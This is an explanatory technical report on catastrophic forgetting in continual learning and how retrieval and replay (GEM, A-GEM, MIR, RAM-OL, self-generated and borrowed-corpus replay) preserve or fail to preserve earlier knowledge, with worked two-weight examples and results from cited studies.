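# Catastrophic forgetting in retrieval-augmented continual learning: what external retrieval can and cannot preserve

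## What is catastrophic forgetting, and where can retrieval enter a model that keeps learning?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. It affects neural networks and other models that store everything they learn in one shared set of adjustable numbers, the weights. It is mostly not a problem when a model trains once on a fixed collection of examples in shuffled order. It becomes a problem when a model trains on a non-stationary stream, which is data that arrive in sequence from a distribution that changes over time. Last year's examples may be gone by the time the model trains on this year's. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such streams.

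Some systems keep past information outside the weights by pairing a predictor, the model whose weights turn an input into an output, with an external store, a collection of records that a program can add, search and delete one by one. Adding a record leaves the others unchanged, whereas an ordinary weight update can alter what the model learned earlier. Even with its old records intact, the system may perform poorly on old data, depending on how later training changed the predictor's weights.

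### The first demonstrations

The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a small network that learned sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a 1, until it got them all right, and then trained on the 17 that involve a 2. Within one to five trials of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials the score was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. Early in the second round, the network even got 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 wrong, although they belonged to both sets.

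All memories suffer some interference, so the network's forgetting has to be compared with people's. McCloskey and Cohen also used a network to repeat a classic experiment in which volunteers learn word pairs (locomotive–dishtowel) and then learn new partners for the same first words (locomotive–banana). According to *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), people can still recall more than half of the first list by the time they have mastered the second. The network had lost practically the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right.

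Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a family of networks that had to recognise studied items. He also found that as the networks learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either fell or failed to rise steadily.

These experiments scored a network by whether it still produced the right answer, which is a fairly blunt test. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Relearning was often very quick, so something must have survived in the weights. French adds that later work found cases where more was lost. The same ambiguity arises with large language models. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, describes one study in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, more so in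 larger models within a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. It describes another that traced part of such losses to "spurious forgetting", in which the model loses the ability to do the task but keeps the underlying knowledge, and the ability can be recovered. A low score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has left the weights.

### How training on one task damages another

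Two weights are enough to show the mechanism. Let the model be

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from weights (0, 0), it reaches (1, 1), and the model outputs 1 + 1 = 2.

Task B is also a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 0. With weights (1, 1), the model outputs 1, which is wrong. Because x₂ is 0, w₂ does not affect the error and training does not change it. Training lowers w₁ to 0 and stops at weights (0, 1). The output on task B is now correct, but the output on task A has dropped from 2 to 1.

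The order of training caused the forgetting, not a lack of capacity. The weights (0, 2) give 0 + 2 = 2 on task A and 0 on task B, so they fit both, and a model trained on the two examples together would have ended up there.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) works out the general theory of this case. When a linear model has more weights than a task can determine, many settings of the weights fit the task perfectly, and gradient descent stops at the one nearest to where it started, whether or not it also fits earlier tasks. The amount of forgetting depends on the angle θ between the inputs of the two tasks. With two tasks seen once each, the worst-case loss is proportional to cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), which is zero when the inputs point the same way or are at right angles, and greatest at 45 degrees, the angle between (1,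 1) and (1, 0). If task B had used the input (1, −1), which is at a right angle to (1, 1), no correction for B could have changed the answer on A.

Returning to old tasks reduces forgetting considerably. If the two-weight model alternates between A and B, its error on A after each round of B is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on towards zero. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that when tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or in random order, even the worst-case forgetting shrinks towards zero. This guarantee doesn't extend to a long series of tasks that each appear once, and they construct such a series in which the model loses almost all of its earlier performance. All of these results assume that a single setting of the weights fits every task, which is no longer true once the right answers change.

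In larger networks, inputs pass through internal layers, and what matters is how much the internal patterns for old and new material overlap. French argued that less overlap means less interference, and several early remedies worked by making the patterns sparser. But as McClelland and colleagues point out, overlap also lets a network apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows. A lookup table, the extreme case with no overlap, can add new entries without disturbing old ones, but it returns nothing for an input it does not contain. Researchers call the general tension between stability (keeping what is still valid) and plasticity (taking in what is new) the stability–plasticity dilemma.

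### When forgetting is a fault and when it is correct

"Still valid" is the part of that definition that causes difficulty, because a stream can change in more than one way.

An input shift changes which inputs arrive but not the right answer to each. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial data streams, gives the example of snow, which changes the pictures a road camera takes but not whether an object in them is a car. In symbols, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the distribution of answers given an input, P(y | X), does not. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in P(y | X), the right answer to the same input. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election. A recurring regime is an earlier distribution that returns, such as the shopping habits of December.

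Papers define drift differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) uses "virtual drift" for roughly what this report calls an input shift and "real drift" for a change in the answers. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves "drift" for changes that nobody could foresee, so it treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept itself. That is reasonable, since a model that receives the date as an input could in principle learn the December pattern as an ordinary rule. However, it would still have to retain that rule through eleven months of training without a December example.

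Under an input shift, forgetting is a fault because the old knowledge is still correct. The detector that has spent a winter on snowy roads will need its summer knowledge again. Tasks A and B above are also an input shift, since one rule (output = 2x₂) covers both. The model may still have something to learn when the rule stays the same. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" shift, in which inputs become concentrated in a region that was rare before, where the model had learned only a rough approximation of the rule.

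Now suppose that task B had been the input (1, 1) with target 0. No weights can produce both 2 and 0 for the same input, so the model has to forget A to learn B, and it should. Keeping the old answer would be a different mistake, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) names "catastrophic memorizing". Real cases are often mixed. An election changes the answers to a few questions about a country but leaves most of them the same, so a model should forget only the outdated answers. This is hard when the same weights produce both the outdated answers and the ones that are still correct.

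Recurring regimes make the problem harder, because an answer that is wrong now can become right again later. A model that erases the answer performs well in the meantime but then has to relearn it from scratch. An external store is attractive here because it can, for example, keep December records through the summer, provided that the system does not apply them in July.

Cossu and colleagues observe that work on continual learning rarely looks at streams in which right answers change. The standard test in continual learning splits a collection of images by class. A network trains on pictures of the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. With plain training, it ends up with almost no accuracy on any pair but the last. Methods from the neighbouring field of streaming machine learning instead adapt quickly to current data and usually discard the past. Most published forgetting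 scores therefore come from settings where all forgetting counts as a fault, and they do not transfer directly to a stream with concept drift.

### Measuring transfer between tasks

The usual scores come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). The model trains on the tasks in sequence, and after each one the experimenter tests it on every task, including those it hasn't trained on yet. The results form a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented case with three tasks, where a model with random weights would score 50% on each.

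| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. For each task except the last, take the final accuracy and subtract the accuracy right after training on that task, then average:

BWT = [(60 − 90) + (80 − 90)] / 2 = −20 percentage points.

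A large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. A positive value would mean that later tasks had improved the earlier ones, which does happen.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on tasks not yet trained on. For each task except the first, take the accuracy just before the model trains on it and subtract the baseline:

FWT = [(60 − 50) + (60 − 50)] / 2 = +10 percentage points.

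Neither number means much without the average final accuracy, which is (60 + 80 + 90) / 3, or about 77%. A model that never learns anything, for example, has a backward transfer of zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran experiments on twenty tasks made of handwritten digits, each task rotated by its own fixed angle. Twenty separate small networks, one per task, forgot nothing because no later training changed them, but their average accuracy after one pass through the data was only 0.56. One larger network trained on the same data in shuffled order reached 0.83. The separate networks were smaller, each had only 1,000 training examples, and later tasks could not improve the networks for earlier ones. When a single network learned the tasks in sequence, increasing the training from one pass per task to five lowered its backward transfer from −0.08 to −0.40 and its average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.43.

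The formula for backward transfer also omits performance between first learning a task and the final test. It uses only the diagonal and last row of the matrix, so a model that fails on task 1 for months and recovers just before the final test gets the same score as one that never failed. For a recurring regime, performance during those months may matter most. And if the right answers to task 1 have changed in the meantime, a model scores higher on the old test set by giving outdated answers.

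*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses the pretrained language model before any update as its baseline, instead of random weights, which makes sense for a model that already knows a great deal. Its protocol also allows any kind of update between tasks, including writing to an external memory without changing the weights. The matrix can therefore be used to evaluate a predictor and its store together, but the matrix alone can't show which of the two failed.

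### Two kinds of memory

The idea of giving a learning system two memories comes largely from complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995. They began with patients who had lost the hippocampus. These patients could hardly form new memories of events and had lost recent ones, but they kept memories from long before the damage. Animal experiments showed a similar pattern. In two studies, rats performed at chance if their hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience, but later damage did much less harm.

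On their account, the hippocampus records individual episodes quickly, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from many of them. The hippocampus reinstates its memories from time to time, mixed in with others, and each reinstatement changes the neocortex a little. They argue that this slow learning protects the neocortex from catastrophic interference. In one simulation, they taught a network that had already learned facts about plants and animals that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they trained it repeatedly on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other things. When they mixed the penguin facts with the rest of the material, it took longer to learn them but lost far less.

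The split now looks too simple as an account of the brain. People can learn the structure of a new situation within minutes, and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* reviews findings that implicate the hippocampus in this learning as well. The computational argument still holds, because it applies to any learner with shared weights.

In machine learning, the external store serves as the fast system and the predictor's weights as the slow one. Consolidation means moving content that is repeatedly useful from the store into the weights. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue for combining a long-term memory that stores experience immediately with a core model that is updated infrequently from that memory. Most working systems have only the memory. *The Interference Gap* (2026) describes standard retrieval as a fast store without consolidation,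 and gives this as part of the reason similar passages remain easy to confuse.

### The parts of a retrieval system and the points where it can act

A record in the store may be a training example with its answer, a passage of text, or a log of something the system did. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each record into a vector (a list of numbers) called its key. The index is the searchable collection of keys. When a new input comes in, the encoder turns it into a vector called the query. The system then searches the index for the keys closest to the query and fetches their records before the predictor runs. Each step can fail while the others work. In an access failure, a record is intact in the store but the system doesn't retrieve it when it's needed.

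The two-weight model can also have a store that holds both examples, with each input as its key. For the query (1, 1), the nearest key is an exact match, so the store returns the right answer, 2, whatever has happened to the weights. For the query (2, 2), the nearest key is still (1, 1), so copying its stored answer gives 2 again. But the rule that covers both tasks, with weights (0, 2), gives 4.

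Retrieval can be used during the predictor's training to select old examples to mix in with the new ones. Training again on old examples is called replay. In the small model, replaying the example from task A while training on task B leads to the weights (0, 2) and prevents the model from forgetting task A.

Retrieval can also act later, on one prediction at a time. For the input (1, 1), the weights (0, 1) give 1, but the stored value is 2. The system can replace the model's output with the stored value or use something in between. It can also use local adaptation, a temporary weight change made from the retrieved neighbours for a single prediction. Training briefly on the retrieved record moves the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), which makes the output 2. The system then discards the change, which would otherwise make the output on task B 0.5 instead of the target 0.

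The third possibility requires a predictor that can use text in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents and adds the results to a language model's input. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent learning* that the system in effect just puts each document before the question. The weights stay the same, and the output changes because the input has changed. The collection need not be fixed. Hou and colleagues trace how RAG has developed into memory systems that also write to the collection and keep its contents between sessions.

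Supplying text can help a language model even when its weights have lost no information. A model trained on "X is Y's son" often fails when asked who X's parent is, though it can easily infer the answer when the sentence is in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that training ties a fact to the form in which it appeared, and that retrieving the original training example makes the fact available for other uses.

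## How does replaying past examples protect the weights, and does retrieving the right ones help?

Replay protects the weights by changing the loss, the measure of the model's errors that gradient descent lowers. In plain training on a stream, the loss covers only the current data, so damage to old answers does not show up in it. Replay adds a term for the old data:

L(w) = L_new(w) + λ L_old(w).

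Here w stands for all the weights, L_new is the average error on current examples, L_old is the average error on examples from the store, and λ sets how much the old examples count.

For the two-weight model, take half the squared error as the loss and set λ to 1. Task A was the input (1, 1) with target 2, and task B was the input (1, 0) with target 0. Replaying A while training on B gives

L(w) = ½w₁² + ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)².

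Only the weights (0, 2) make both terms zero, and gradient descent finds them. Starting from (1, 1), where A is already correct, a step of size 0.5 leads to (0.5, 1). Training on B alone would have produced the same first step, because an example that the model gets right contributes nothing to the gradient. This step lowers the output on A from 2 to 1.5, so the replayed example now contributes to the gradient and moves that output back toward 2. The next steps go to (0.5, 1.25) and (0.375, 1.375), and the weights eventually converge to (0, 2).

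This works because one rule fits both tasks. If task B had assigned the target 0 to task A's input, the combined loss would be lowest at an output of 1, halfway between the outdated answer and the current one.

### Replay compared with a constraint on updates

Old examples can also constrain updates. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with their transfer scores, checks each proposed update against every earlier task. If the update would raise the loss on any task's stored examples, GEM replaces it with the closest update that would not. The check uses the whole store at every step, so it becomes slow as tasks accumulate. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaces the separate constraints with a single one on the average loss over old tasks. This needs much less computation, but it allows the loss on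 one old task to rise if lower losses on others offset it.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new batch, and g_ref the gradient on a random batch from the store. If the product g·g_ref is zero or positive, a small step that lowers the new loss won't raise the old one, and A-GEM takes the step unchanged. If the product is negative, A-GEM first removes the part of g that conflicts with the old examples:

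g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref.

In the two-weight model, the first step again goes to (0.5, 1), since g_ref is zero while A is still correct. At that point g = (0.5, 0) and g_ref = (−0.5, −0.5). Their dot product is −0.25, and the formula gives g̃ = (0.25, −0.25). A step against this gradient lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount, so the output on A stays at 1.5. Training ends at (0, 1.5), with B correct and A still wrong. A smaller step size would have reduced the initial damage, but the constraint only stops the old loss from rising further and does nothing to bring it back down.

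Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) compared A-GEM with plain replay, which trains on ten new examples and ten random stored ones at every step. On a benchmark of 85 image classes split into 17 tasks, replay was 1.7 percentage points ahead with one stored image per class and more than 5 points ahead with 13. They found that methods that use the store only as a constraint underfit the old data.

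In the same experiments, storing one image per class raised average accuracy by about 15 points over methods without a store, and storing 13 per class raised it by about 28. According to the researchers' analysis, the network can still generalise from so few images because training on later tasks acts as a regulariser, keeping it from fitting them too closely.

### Which examples to keep

When there isn't room for every example, the usual way to choose which to keep is reservoir sampling. A store with room for M examples keeps the first M. After that, the n-th example enters with probability M/n and replaces a stored example picked at random. Every example seen so far is then equally likely to be in the store, and the method doesn't require knowing the length of the stream in advance.

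The sample kept for replay can be a small fraction of the stream. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports a test in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions. Over a sequence of tasks with 900 million frames, a system replaying from a reservoir of 5 million frames forgot only slightly more than one with a store of 450 million.

Reservoir sampling works poorly when the store is small relative to the number of things it has to cover. With one slot per class on average, Chaudhry and Rohrbach's team found it 3.5 points worse than a rule that guaranteed each class a place, because it had evicted some early classes altogether. If 85 equally common classes share 85 slots at random, each class has about a 37% chance of ending up with none. With three slots per class, the chance is 5%, which fits the team's finding that reservoir sampling was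 the best rule from about three examples per class upwards. Rare regimes in a long stream can be lost in the same way, because a reservoir allots space by frequency. A regime that made up one example in 10,000 will probably have no record in a store of 1,000.

More complex rules for choosing which examples to store have had mixed results. *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (Araujo, Balabin et al., 2022) compared seven selection rules on a language model that learned five text-classification datasets in sequence. The store held 10% of the data, and replay was sparse, at the 1% rate used in an earlier system, MbPA++. Reservoir sampling had the highest average accuracy, 71.0%. Keeping the examples with the highest loss gave 63.7%, and keeping the most "surprising" ones gave 60.9%. Both of those rules filled the store with examples from the latest tasks,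 because a model tends to get new material wrong. The better rules often differed by less than the spread between runs, and on question answering a store balanced by task did slightly better than reservoir sampling.

This kind of rule keeps or discards each example based on the model's state when the example arrives, and a discarded example can't be recovered if that choice turns out to be wrong. Selecting examples during replay avoids this problem because those not chosen at one step remain available at the next.

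### Retrieving what an update would damage

Random replay spends much of its effort on examples that the current update isn't harming. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, look for the ones it is. Their method, MIR, first computes the update that the new batch alone would cause, giving trial weights w′. It draws a random set of candidates from the store, 50 in most of the experiments, and scores each one by how much the trial update would raise its loss:

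s(x) = loss on x with weights w′ − loss on x with weights w.

The real update then trains on the new batch together with the ten candidates that have the highest scores.

Suppose the two-weight model's store also holds the inputs (0, 1) with target 2 and (1, −1) with target −2, which follow the same rule as A and B. The trial step for task B moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). The loss on A rises from 0 to 0.125. The loss on (0, 1) stays at 0.5, since w₁ has no effect on it, and the loss on (1, −1) falls from 2 to 1.125. MIR retrieves A, although A has the smallest loss of the three, because it ranks examples by how much the update would increase their loss. An example gets no priority just because the model has never learned it.

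The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. The network saw each new photograph once and at the end had to choose among all ten classes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Stored images per class | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay | 27.5 | 33.1 | 41.3 |
| MIR | 29.8 | 40.0 | 47.6 |

Plain training scored 18.4%, and one pass over the same data in shuffled order scored 60.8%. GEM scored only 17.5% even with 100 images per class, although it beat random replay on a simpler handwritten-digit test.

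MIR does more computation per step than random replay, which could explain part of its lead. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, one MIR step takes roughly three times as much as a random replay step. Aljundi and colleagues also ran random replay with five updates per batch, which takes more computation than a single MIR step. Its accuracy rose only to 42.4%, so the choice of examples clearly mattered here.

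MIR's advantage was smaller on a sequence of 20 tasks from another image collection. It cut forgetting from 23.5 to 18.0 points, but final accuracy hardly changed (25.2% against 24.7%), so the model must have peaked about five points lower on each task. Replaying the examples most at risk of being forgotten seems to have reduced the model's plasticity somewhat in this case.

### Nearest-neighbour replay on drifting streams

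All of these image tests are input shifts, in which a picture's label never changes. *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation* (Du, 2025) tests retrieval on three real data streams used to study concept drift. Its method, RAM-OL, adds a store of past examples to a small network with one hidden layer. For each new example, the network makes a prediction, receives the right answer and updates its weights once. The system uses the hidden layer's output as the key for retrieval. Before each update, it retrieves the stored examples with the closest keys and trains on them together with the new example.

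In the ungated version, the loss is the error on the new example plus β times the average error on the neighbours. The gated version has three safeguards against misleading records. A time gate excludes neighbours more than H steps old. A similarity gate gives each neighbour a weight that shrinks with its distance d, in proportion to exp(−d/τ), and drops any whose weight is too far below the largest. A gradient gate gives the new example a weight of 1 and the neighbours a combined weight of α, which is at most 1, then divides the total by 1 + α.

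The first stream contains electricity prices from New South Wales, and the task is to predict whether the price will be above or below its recent average. The second asks whether the total electricity load of 370 customers will rise, and the third whether a flight will be late. These are the final accuracies, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Stream | No store | Ungated replay | Gated replay |
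|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 0.8327 ± 0.0011 | 0.8445 ± 0.0003 | 0.8422 ± 0.0009 |
| Electricity load | 0.6857 ± 0.0421 | 0.7393 ± 0.0006 | 0.7258 ± 0.0018 |
| Airline delays | 0.7119 ± 0.0002 | 0.7104 ± 0.0005 | 0.7120 ± 0.0000 |

Replay raised accuracy by about one point on electricity prices and four to five points on electricity load, but made almost no difference on flights. The gates lowered accuracy on both electricity streams and raised it by 0.16 of a point on flights.

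The largest gain, on the load stream, is also the least certain. The network without a store varied by 4.2 points from run to run, nearly as much as the gain, and with three runs, one bad run could account for much of the difference. Replay brought useful stability, but a lower learning rate might have done the same, and Du compares RAM-OL with only one network that lacks a store.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with random replay, so it can't show that retrieving similar examples helped. Training on several examples at once gives a steadier gradient, whichever examples are used. The ungated loss also adds the neighbours' term without scaling the total down, which can make each update larger and so help the model keep up with a changing stream. A control that drew the same number of examples at random from the same store would have separated these explanations, as it did for MIR.

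Du's ablation removes one gate at a time and runs each variant once on the price stream. The gated versions all had a final accuracy between 0.8426 and 0.8434. Removing the time gate changed neither the final nor the average accuracy to four decimal places, so the gate probably excluded nothing important. The store deletes its oldest record whenever it is full, so it may never have held anything older than the gate allowed.

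That deletion rule limits what RAM-OL can do for recurring regimes, which are the paper's main argument for retrieval. A first-in-first-out store of B records covers only the last B steps. The price stream has 48 examples a day, so keeping last December's records until this December takes about 17,500 slots. Du calls the store small but does not give its size. It may well cover daily and weekly cycles. A reservoir of the same size would keep some records from every season, but fewer from the past week.

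The accuracy scores also come from the next example in the stream, so they measure how well the network keeps up with new data. Du didn't test it again on old data, so the results provide little evidence about forgetting in the sense of backward transfer.

### What the theory of drifting streams implies for retrieval

Du supports the method with a bound on regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that always uses the best model for the current moment. According to Du, earlier work shows that good algorithms achieve regret of order √T + V_T, where T is the number of steps and V_T is the total amount of change in the stream, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. One source Du gives for this is Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*. Their results are different. When the learner sees only noisy gradients, as it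 does when it trains on one example at a time, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) for convex losses, and √(V_T T) for strongly convex ones.

A convex loss is bowl-shaped, and a strongly convex one curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. With T = 10,000 and V_T = 10, and leaving out constant factors, Du's formula gives 110, while the other two give 1,000 for convex losses and about 316 for strongly convex ones. √(T) + V_T is therefore a true but loose lower limit, and it is too optimistic as a guarantee of what an algorithm can achieve in either setting. Du is right that regret must grow in proportion to T when the total change does, as Besbes and colleagues prove. None of these results applies directly to RAM-OL's network, because its loss isn't convex.

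An algorithm can reach the best rates by restarting a standard learning method at fixed intervals, largely ignoring everything from before the last restart. Long-term memory therefore does not improve the rate in the worst case, because V_T measures how much a stream changes but not whether it returns to an earlier state. An argument for retrieval has to assume that earlier states recur. Du assumes this, but supports the resulting benefit with an informal argument and no proof.

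### When to replay

Researchers have studied when language models should replay past examples, as well as which examples to replay. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its replay schedule on research showing that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. It measures time by how far the model's weights have moved. The total movement over the first 24 training steps on a new task counts as one "day", and the system replays stored examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days. It stores 2% of the data from each earlier task. During replay, a penalty also keeps the weights close to their values at the end of the previous task, and the penalty is stronger when the weights are changing fast.

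On a benchmark of 15 text-generation tasks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 42.1 with Feng and colleagues' system, compared with 34.7 with replay at fixed intervals and 48.2 when trained on all tasks together. Timing explains less than half of the 7.4-point gap between their system and fixed-interval replay. When they switched their system to fixed intervals, its score dropped by only 2.4 points on the one task order they tested, and removing the penalty on weight changes lowered it by 2.6.

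Among schedules with the same amount of replay, those with growing gaps between replays scored between 41.5 and 42.5, equal gaps scored 40.9, and shrinking gaps scored 37.2. Replaying early, while the weights are changing fastest, seems to help. The special clock contributed less, as replacing it with a plain count of steps lowered the score by 1.2 points. The two clocks also give similar timings. The seventh "day" fell between steps 140 and 180 depending on the task, and a plain count would put it at step 168.

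### Facts that have nothing to do with each other

Replaying a sample of old data helps a network retain the rest only if the sample carries information about the rest. For example, replaying a few pictures of cats helps a network keep recognising other cats, but replaying one person's date of birth doesn't help it remember anyone else's.

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 facts it did not already know, until it answered all of them correctly. When they then trained it on a second set of facts, accuracy on the first set fell to 39.8% for trivia questions and 13.5% for random pairs of character strings. Training on code, mathematics and chat instead reduced accuracy less, to 57.9% and 38.9% respectively. Mixing 10% of the first facts into the second round of training helped, but did not raise accuracy above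 60% when the second dataset was also factual.

When the second round used non-factual data, replaying the same 10% raised accuracy from 40.1% to 83.9%. The replayed facts account for only a small part of that increase, so the model must have recovered many facts that were not replayed. Those facts were evidently still in the weights in some form, as in the cases of spurious forgetting described earlier.

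The most effective remedy, from Chen and colleagues, used none of the old facts. They mixed random word sequences into the first round of training and general text into the second, with two mixed-in examples for every fact. After a second round of facts, accuracy on the trivia questions was 88.9% with the mixtures and 39.8% without them. On the random strings, it was 53.2% with the mixtures and 13.5% without them, while replaying 10% of the strings gave 41.6%. They argue that the first mixture makes the model store the facts in earlier and more varied layers, and the second keeps it from fitting the new data too narrowly. The benefit depends on the model, since Mistral-7B kept 83.2% of the trivia without any help and only 80.5% with the mixtures.

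### Replaying text that the model writes itself

A system that has no old examples can sometimes generate them, though this is difficult with images. Aljundi and colleagues replayed pictures from a generative model with some success on handwritten digits, but could not make it work on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tried storing compressed photographs. Because the network saw old images only as reconstructions and new ones in their original form, it tended to assign any photograph in its original form to a class from the latest task. Passing the new images through the same compression improved the results considerably.

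Language models are better suited to generating their own replay examples, because they are trained to produce text that resembles their training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) sample text from a model before fine-tuning it, then replay the samples. In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of addition in turn. Without replay, it lost each skill as it learned the next, but with self-generated replay it kept all four. In a larger test, they trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replaying self-generated samples prevented forgetting about as well as replaying the real training data.

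The usual replay loss trains the model to predict the next token of the replayed text. Marek and colleagues get better results with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises differences between the probabilities that the old and new models assign to every possible next token. On text that the old model wrote, the two losses have the same average gradient, but the KL gradient is less noisy because it uses all the probabilities instead of one sampled token.

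Replay can't help when the model has no capacity left. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, which brought it close to that limit. When they then fine-tuned it on Spanish with KL replay, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Changing the strength of the replay term only shifted the balance between the two languages. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

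In the two-weight example, a third task with an unrelated rule would have the same effect. Two weights can satisfy two independent requirements exactly, but with more requirements the model can only spread the error among them. The saturated model was tiny, but developers often train small models on far more data than is usually recommended, to make them cheap to run. Marek and colleagues put the extreme at 60,000 tokens per parameter. Such models probably have the least room for updates and the most to gain from storing new information externally.

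### Borrowing old data from a public corpus

The original training data of most published models is unavailable, so another option is to replay similar text from elsewhere. Marek and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed the public training text of a different model, OLMo 3, in place of the original data. They measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

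The substitute text almost completely prevented forgetting when used with the KL loss, working as well as text the model had generated itself, but with the ordinary next-token loss it caused more forgetting than no replay at all. This is probably because the ordinary loss trains the model to imitate the substitute text, as if it were another new dataset. The KL loss only trains the model to keep making the predictions it made before, and almost any reasonably similar text can be used to check those predictions.

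Retrieval could improve on a fixed substitute by choosing text to suit the material at hand. *Forging a Dynamic Memory*, a 2026 study of medical models that handle both images and text, builds a database of 18 million items from scientific papers in PubMed, a public biomedical index. The system searches this database during fine-tuning and uses what it finds to guide the updates. It also uses distillation, in which the updated model learns to match the outputs of an earlier one, and adjusts the mix of reference data as training proceeds. The study reports the best results on every measure of its own benchmark, which tests new tasks, large changes of domain and the retention of fine detail. Those results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much retrieval contributed. The Llama results on Verilog are more direct evidence that borrowed data can replace the original, and they suggest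 that distillation may matter as much as the search.

A public corpus can substitute only for public knowledge. It will contain plenty about how pneumonia looks on an X-ray, but nothing about the quirks of one hospital's scanner.

### How much to store, and how much to recompute

Compression lets a limited store hold more examples. Aljundi and colleagues reduced each CIFAR-10 photograph to 320 numbers, about a tenth of its original size. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for numerical predictions in settings such as factories. It summarises the stream as prototypes, or typical examples, and generates replay data from those instead of keeping original records. The system forgot less than ordinary replay on most of the datasets tested. It also avoids keeping private data,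 but loses any detail the prototypes leave out.

Such savings have a limit. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng proved in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) that a learner that learns tasks one after another needs, in the worst case, memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. This memory includes everything the learner carries forward, both weights and store, so no replay method can get around the result. Tasks that share a lot of structure may need much less. The requirement is also far milder if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times, which a complete archive allows but a real stream seldom does.

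For many organisations, disk space is cheap and training is expensive. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, a 2023 paper by Prabhu and colleagues, therefore gave every method the same amount of computation and generous access to old data. On two large image collections, none of the more elaborate methods they tested beat simple replay with uniform sampling. MIR's success on CIFAR-10 shows that careful selection can be worth the extra computation in a small experiment with a small store. At a larger scale, a method has to beat random replay that uses the same computation for extra training steps. RAM-OL took between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long to run as its baseline, and it has not been tested against random replay given that extra computation.

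Replay can also save computation. Without it, the standard way to limit forgetting in a language model is to fine-tune with a low learning rate, but Marek and colleagues found that halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given score. When they mixed old text into each batch, they could use a high rate, and the model reached the same level in Spanish much sooner with little damage to its English.

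## Can stored examples repair a prediction after the weights have forgotten?

Replay is meant to keep the weights from forgetting. A system can instead let the weights forget and use stored examples when asked about old material. This repairs only that prediction and leaves the weights as damaged as before.

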